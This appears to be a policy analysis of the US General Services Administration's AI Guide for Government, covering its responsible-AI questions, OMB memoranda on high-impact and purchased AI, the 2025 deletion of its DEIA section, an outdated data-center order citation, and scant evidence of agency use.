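Chapter 3 gives teams four groups of questions. The questions appear in both GSA's 2023 print and the later text, which has a new opening for the chapter.

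The first group concerns the root problem. GSA asks why the team wants to use AI at all and whether it has "evaluated alternative solutions". The benefits agency considered a clearer form at this point. The second group concerns accountability to users. When the system goes wrong, GSA asks, "who is responsible for noticing and correcting this?" If the benefits agency can't name the person who reads the monthly sample, nobody may notice the rise to 9 percent.

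The questions on harm ask about possible negative effects, how to measure them, and who is "directly and indirectly impacted". The sorting model directly affects people who write by hand, many of whom may be elderly. It also indirectly affects people who wait longer because routine claims have filled the urgent queue. The last group of questions, on monitoring, covers management reviews, automatic checks for drift, and whether people know about the system and can contest its decisions. Claimants whose files are in the wrong queue have little use for a right to object if the agency hasn't told them that it uses a model.

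These questions could have exposed the handwriting problem before the evaluation did, but they help much less once a team has found a problem and has a deadline to meet. If the benefits team had discovered the 19 percent error rate a week before launch, it could have recorded the figure under "harm" and launched anyway. GSA sets no limit that the model would have exceeded, names no official who must approve the answers, and doesn't require anyone to stop.

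GSA says the questions are meant to start discussions and are not official standards. This is partly fair, because no single error rate would suit both a claims sorter and a translation tool. Early discussion also takes little effort. GSA advises teams to ask different people the same question and write down the answers, which gives a later reviewer something to check.

But the chapter itself says that high-level AI principles must become "actionable steps". *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law journal article, uses the term "intermediate instruments" for tools that turn such principles into structures and procedures. GSA's questions are only part of such a tool, because they don't link answers to decisions.

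M-25-21 makes that connection for high-impact AI. Before deployment, OMB requires a written impact assessment, comments from a reviewer who took no part in development, and the signature of the person who accepts the risk. Agencies must discontinue a use that doesn't meet the minimum practices, which gives these requirements some force. OMB sets no maximum error rate either, so a model that fails on 19 percent of handwritten claims might still go ahead, but a named official would be accountable for it. The Federation of American Scientists argued in 2026 that the memorandum makes consistent implementation harder by leaving much to each agency.

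An agency can add what the guide's questions leave out: a specific limit, a person who approves the launch, and a fallback. Before seeing test results, the benefits agency could decide that no large group of claimants may have an error rate above 8 percent. The head of the claims division would approve the launch, and clerks would go back to sorting by hand if a monthly sample exceeded the limit.

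### When the agency rents the model

The lifecycle fits less well when an agency doesn't train its own model. Many agencies can now rent a general-purpose language model that a company has already trained on a vast amount of text. GSA (2025) describes government-wide purchasing agreements and a shared platform, USAi, where agencies can test AI tools.

With a rented model, the benefits agency could describe its three queues in a written instruction and start testing the same day. It would not need 240,000 past claims for training, but it would still need a few thousand correctly sorted ones to measure errors. Steps 2 to 4 would take less work, and evaluation would make up a larger share of the total. If the model did badly on handwritten claims, the team could reword the instruction, send those claims to clerks or switch vendors. Some vendors also let customers adjust a model with their own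 data, but the team could not rebuild it from scratch.

The choice between building and buying is also less clear now. The agency would build the sorting tool, but a vendor would control the part that does the sorting, which is close to the dependence GSA warns about for core functions.

Performance can also drift when the vendor replaces the model, even if the claims stay the same. Monthly samples would reveal this only after some claims had gone to the wrong queue. OMB's M-25-22 encourages agencies to write contracts that require a new version to meet performance standards before release, or require the vendor to restore the old one. It also tells them to consider requiring notice of new features. Contracts must permanently bar vendors from training commercially available AI on an agency's non-public data without its explicit consent. These terms cover risks that the guide's seven steps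 leave out, although M-25-22 does not discuss the guide.

GSA's *Generative AI and Specialized Computing Infrastructure Acquisition Resource Guide*, a separate handbook for purchasing staff released in April 2024, gives advice better suited to rented models. It tells agencies to check first whether software they already have includes the tool they need, and then to try products in a "sandbox", a small test environment, before making a large purchase. It describes building a model from the ground up as "a significant lift" that only very specific uses may justify, and suggests asking whether vendors store what agency staff type in. Some of the handbook is out of date because it relies on an OMB memorandum that M-25-21 replaced. Its reading list includes the *AI Guide for Government*, but the section on starting a project in Chapter 7 of that guide does not mention the newer handbook.

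## How the guide was revised and how agencies used it

Since the printed copy of 15 August 2023, GSA has deleted the guide's section on diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility (DEIA) from Chapter 3 and written a new opening for that chapter. It has also rewritten a paragraph of Chapter 2 to cite an executive order on data centers. These are the main changes, and most of the rest is the same in a copy of the online text from 12 January 2026.

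| Part of the guide | August 2023 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of Chapter 3 | Eight properties of trustworthy AI; DEIA is "essential" | Four priorities: accuracy and performance; explainability and interpretability; security and resilience; privacy and compliance |
| Section 3.2 | The case for DEIA, with two examples | Deleted; the questions about responsible AI take its number |
| Questions about responsible AI | Ask about equitable outcomes and the people affected | Unchanged |
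| When to share infrastructure (Chapter 2) | After "more than a few" offices start building AI | As "multiple" offices develop AI; agencies should also prioritize large data centers |
| Artificial general intelligence (Chapter 1) | "Not technically possible" | Unchanged |

### The argument GSA removed

In 2023 GSA opened Chapter 3 with a list from the National Institute of Standards and Technology: accuracy, explainability and interpretability, privacy, reliability, robustness, safety, security and the mitigation of harmful bias. GSA argued that such a list leaves open questions like "safety for whom?" and that a team that gave priority to diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility (DEIA) would be better able to answer them. It called that priority essential but not sufficient, and warned that biased data could lead to discrimination against people of color, women, people with disabilities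 and other marginalized groups.

The first of two examples in Section 3.2 was about missing values in training data. If a dataset has too few records from some group, the team can filter it to bring the groups into better proportion, but this discards usable records. The team can instead collect new data from people in that group, but then it has to decide how to pay them fairly and how to protect information that may be even more sensitive. GSA used the example to show that a choice that looks purely technical can determine who the system works for.

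In the second example, a health insurer wanted to find the patients in greatest need and coordinate their care. It measured need by how much each patient had spent on health care. GSA said white people were more likely to use the health care system, so the measure underestimated the needs of the sickest Black patients. Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes. One saw specialists all year and spent $9,000, while the other couldn't get time off work and spent $4,000. A program that admits everyone who spent more than $6,000 would admit only the first patient, even if the data didn't include race.

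The insurer example was the best part of the deleted section because it is also about accuracy. A model could predict spending almost perfectly and still fail to identify the sickest patients. It could also produce the "consistent, verifiable results based on high-quality data" that GSA asks for in the new opening. One of the surviving questions is about which metrics are important, but it doesn't show an executive how a reasonable-looking metric can mislead.

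GSA's case for diverse teams was weaker. It wrote only that such teams "could be better positioned" to suggest fair metrics, and section 3.2 cited no study. Any team could have caught the insurer's mistake by checking whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill. An agency could therefore reject the claim about teams and keep the lesson about metrics. GSA deleted both, along with sensible advice to review a model repeatedly, starting from the assumption that it is biased, and to be open about any trade-off between bias and performance.

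The new opening doesn't fit the rest of the chapter well. Its four priorities don't include safety or harmful bias, but section 3.1, which GSA didn't change, still includes both in a list that begins "As discussed previously", although nothing earlier in the chapter now discusses them. A later passage on educating the whole team begins "Like previously highlighted" and seems to refer to the deleted section. GSA probably didn't reread the rest of the chapter when it cut that section and replaced the opening. The chapter still covers bias and keeps an example of a self-driving car that injures people with mobility aids because its data consisted mostly of able-bodied pedestrians.

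GSA still does such checks in its own work. In its AI strategy of 30 September 2025, Whitman wrote that GSA tests AI systems for accuracy, robustness, equity and safety before they go into production. Data for AI development must also meet standards for "representativeness and coverage to reduce bias", the same subject as the deleted example about missing values. Officials at other agencies would not learn of these requirements from the guide.

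### When GSA removed the section, and why

The deleted section had its own web page, *Why is DEIA essential for a responsible and trustworthy AI in practice?*, which was still online on 22 February 2025. By 4 March, the table of contents in the guide's printable version no longer listed the section. GSA therefore probably removed it between those dates, though it could have decided to do so somewhat earlier, since a page can stay online after its owner drops it from the contents. The new opening is harder to date. It was online by 12 January 2026, and GSA most likely wrote it when it cut the section.

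On 20 January 2025, President Trump issued one executive order ending federal diversity programs and another rescinding a list of earlier orders. Three days later, GSA told its staff in *Termination of DEI Policies and Directives at U.S. General Services Administration* (2025) to remove all references to diversity programs from its internal and external websites. For the next 30 days, staff who wanted something removed from gsa.gov had to send a request to the communications office rather than delete it themselves.

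The last known copy of the DEIA page dates from 22 February, 30 days after 23 January, though this may be a coincidence. The memo is unclear about whether the waiting period applied to coe.gsa.gov, where the guide is hosted. GSA told staff to track their changes to sites that offices managed directly and to keep copies of what they removed, so the agency may have a record showing when the page was removed.

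The timing suggests that the deletion was part of this wider removal, but the memo does not name the guide. Neither do two memos that followed. GSA's *Termination of Climate Policies and Directives and DEI language* (2025) ordered changes to the agency's rules for software pilots. The next day, GSA's *Revision of Climate Policies and Directives and DEI language* (2025) ordered changes to an advisory committee's charter and to a manual on measuring performance in the agency's public buildings service. Other agencies were making similar changes to their websites at the time. The State Department removed the link to its diversity office, and a page about a Treasury advisory committee on racial equity came down, according to OPB's *Federal agencies begin removing DEI guidance from websites in Trump crackdown* (2025).

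### A data center order in a chapter about teams

In Chapter 2, GSA revised the passage on how an agency moves from scattered AI projects to shared infrastructure. The 2023 version gave a rough rule that once more than a few offices have started building AI, the agency should have critical mass and can move the infrastructure toward a central office. GSA replaced this rule with a paragraph on "robust, scalable AI infrastructure". Citing Executive Order 14141, GSA added that "agencies should prioritize the development of large-scale AI data centers", speed up permits and integrate sustainable power.

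GSA made this change after 14 January 2025, when President Biden signed that order. The sentence is a poor summary of the order, which gave specific jobs to particular departments. For example, the Defense and Energy Departments were to find federal land that private companies could lease for AI data centers. GSA turned this into advice for every agency, although most of the guide's readers don't build data centers or issue permits for them.

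The new sentence also conflicts with the next paragraph, in which GSA reassures readers that "these steps do not require immediate enterprise-wide changes". That was true of the gradual path in the 2023 text, but the steps now include large data centers. An agency with three small projects would do better to ignore the new sentence and follow the old rule.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14141 on 23 July 2025, in Executive Order 14318 on permits for data centers. GSA's guide still cited the revoked order on 12 January 2026, so its other legal references are worth checking before relying on them.

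### What GSA left alone

The terms "generative AI" and "Chief AI Officer" do not appear in the January 2026 text. The guide's closest reference to language models is a line in Chapter 1 that lists summarizing text and answering questions among the uses of reinforcement learning. The gap already existed in the August 2023 print, nine months after ChatGPT's release.

GSA also still writes that all AI in place today is task-specific, which is inconsistent with its own products. GSA says it launched its shared platform, USAi, in August 2025. Whitman describes GSA employees using the platform's general chatbot to draft documents, summarize meeting notes, write first-draft code and look up policy. Agencies can also compare several companies' models there side by side, and can buy AI tools through GSA's government-wide purchasing agreements, known as OneGov. Defending the guide's wording by counting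 everything the chatbot does as a single language task would make almost any system task-specific, and the term would then no longer help an executive decide what to buy.

GSA's supporting argument, that most systems perform worse the more general they are, fairly described many older systems. But successive large language models have improved at writing, translation and programming at the same time.

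GSA calls artificial general intelligence "not technically possible" now and says it may take "decades or centuries". People disagree about what would count as general intelligence, so an agency need not accept that it has arrived or is close. But GSA's range omits the possibility that it takes only years, which would leave an agency the least time to prepare.

These passages affect more than Chapter 1, because much of the guide assumes that agencies use AI through projects run by business units. Whitman sorts GSA's uses of AI into three tiers, and the guide suits two of them fairly well. In one, GSA programs connect a language model to their own software, for instance to find and correct errors in large datasets. In the other, AI is part of a larger product, such as the face matching that Login.gov, the government's shared sign-in service, uses to verify people's identity. Both kinds of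 system have an owner, a purpose and errors that a team can count, so the questions in Chapter 3 and the tests in Chapter 7 still apply.

The remaining tier is the chatbot that every employee can open, and the guide is of little use for it. An employee can ask the chatbot to draft a letter to a member of the public without a business case, a data scientist or a pilot, and the draft may contain a confident but false statement. The guide doesn't cover how staff should check such a draft, what they may type into the chatbot, or whether the business unit or the office that supplied the tool is responsible for a bad letter. Its general advice on accountability suggests that the business unit is responsible, but executives have to infer this themselves.

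### The guide's standing since late 2025

A copy of GSA's *Artificial intelligence guidance and resources* from 22 December 2025 still recommends the guide to government decision makers as a way to learn how to invest in AI. Five days later, the part of the AI in Government Act that gave the AI CoE its duties expired under the act's own terms. This ended the center's specific instruction from Congress but did not require GSA to take the guide down. The wider Centers of Excellence program has a separate law.

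At least part of the guide is still online. GSA's *Responsible and Trustworthy AI Implementation* had the new opening of Chapter 3 on 30 November 2026. A June 2026 copy of GSA's *Ask questions often and repeatedly* still has the introduction to the questions about responsible AI. In July 2026, the Centers of Excellence still promised in GSA's *Moving forward*, the chapter's closing section, to "provide updates as the field grows". The field has grown a great deal since 2023, but neither of GSA's two main revisions updated the guide's account of the technology.

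GSA's *SI governance* page, last updated on 16 October 2026, uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the agency used to write "AI". The Chief AI Officer is now the Chief SI Officer, with almost the same job description. The page does not mention the guide, but this is weak evidence that GSA has dropped it, because the page is about how GSA governs its own systems and the footer still links to the Centers of Excellence. GSA's website now calls its AI tools super intelligence, while the guide says even general intelligence is impossible for now, so a new reader could wonder which describes what the agency is offering.

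### Evidence that agencies used it

Neither the guide nor the resources page includes readership figures or an evaluation of agencies that followed the advice, and the remaining evidence of the guide's use is indirect.

The most direct evidence of the guide's use comes from GSA, which refers readers to it in its 2025 AI strategy and its 2024 purchasing handbook. Other GSA staff evidently knew the guide and thought it worth reading. But because GSA published the guide, its recommendation is little evidence of use elsewhere in the government. Even GSA left the guide's maturity levels out of its 2025 strategy.

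The AI CoE also worked directly with agencies. In Chapter 6, GSA says that it based the program managers' view of the maturity scale on the center's projects with federal partners, market research and case studies. This is good evidence that agencies' experience shaped the guide, but not that any agency went on to follow it.

Outside GSA, the Digital Government Hub, an online library for people who work on public services, hosts the August 2023 print. The listing doesn't show how many people opened the guide or what they did with it. Two versions are now in circulation. The Hub's copy has the DEIA section, the insurer example and the old rule about critical mass, while the version on GSA's own site has the data center order. An agency that cites the guide should give the date of the version it used.

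Another possible sign of the guide's use is the AI Community of Practice, GSA's network for government staff interested in AI, which Chapter 7 invites readers to join. It had more than 4,000 members by June 2024, from GSA, Homeland Security, the Defense Department and elsewhere, according to GSA (2024). Membership is open to any government employee with a .gov or .mil email address and to contractors who support an agency's mission. Because members need not have read the guide and not all readers join, the figure doesn't set a minimum or maximum for its readership.

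The general growth of AI work in government can't be credited to the guide either. In the same June 2024 article, GSA reported a 288 percent increase in hiring for AI-related roles. Chapter 4 of the guide recommends recruiting such people, but agencies had other reasons to hire, including binding instructions from OMB and a sudden supply of useful commercial tools. The government was also recruiting actively. GSA's technology branch took part in job fairs that led to more than 100 interviews and 62 selections, and 40 of those selected had already started work. An agency plan that cited Chapter 2 as its reason for moving data scientists into program offices would be much better evidence of the guide's influence.
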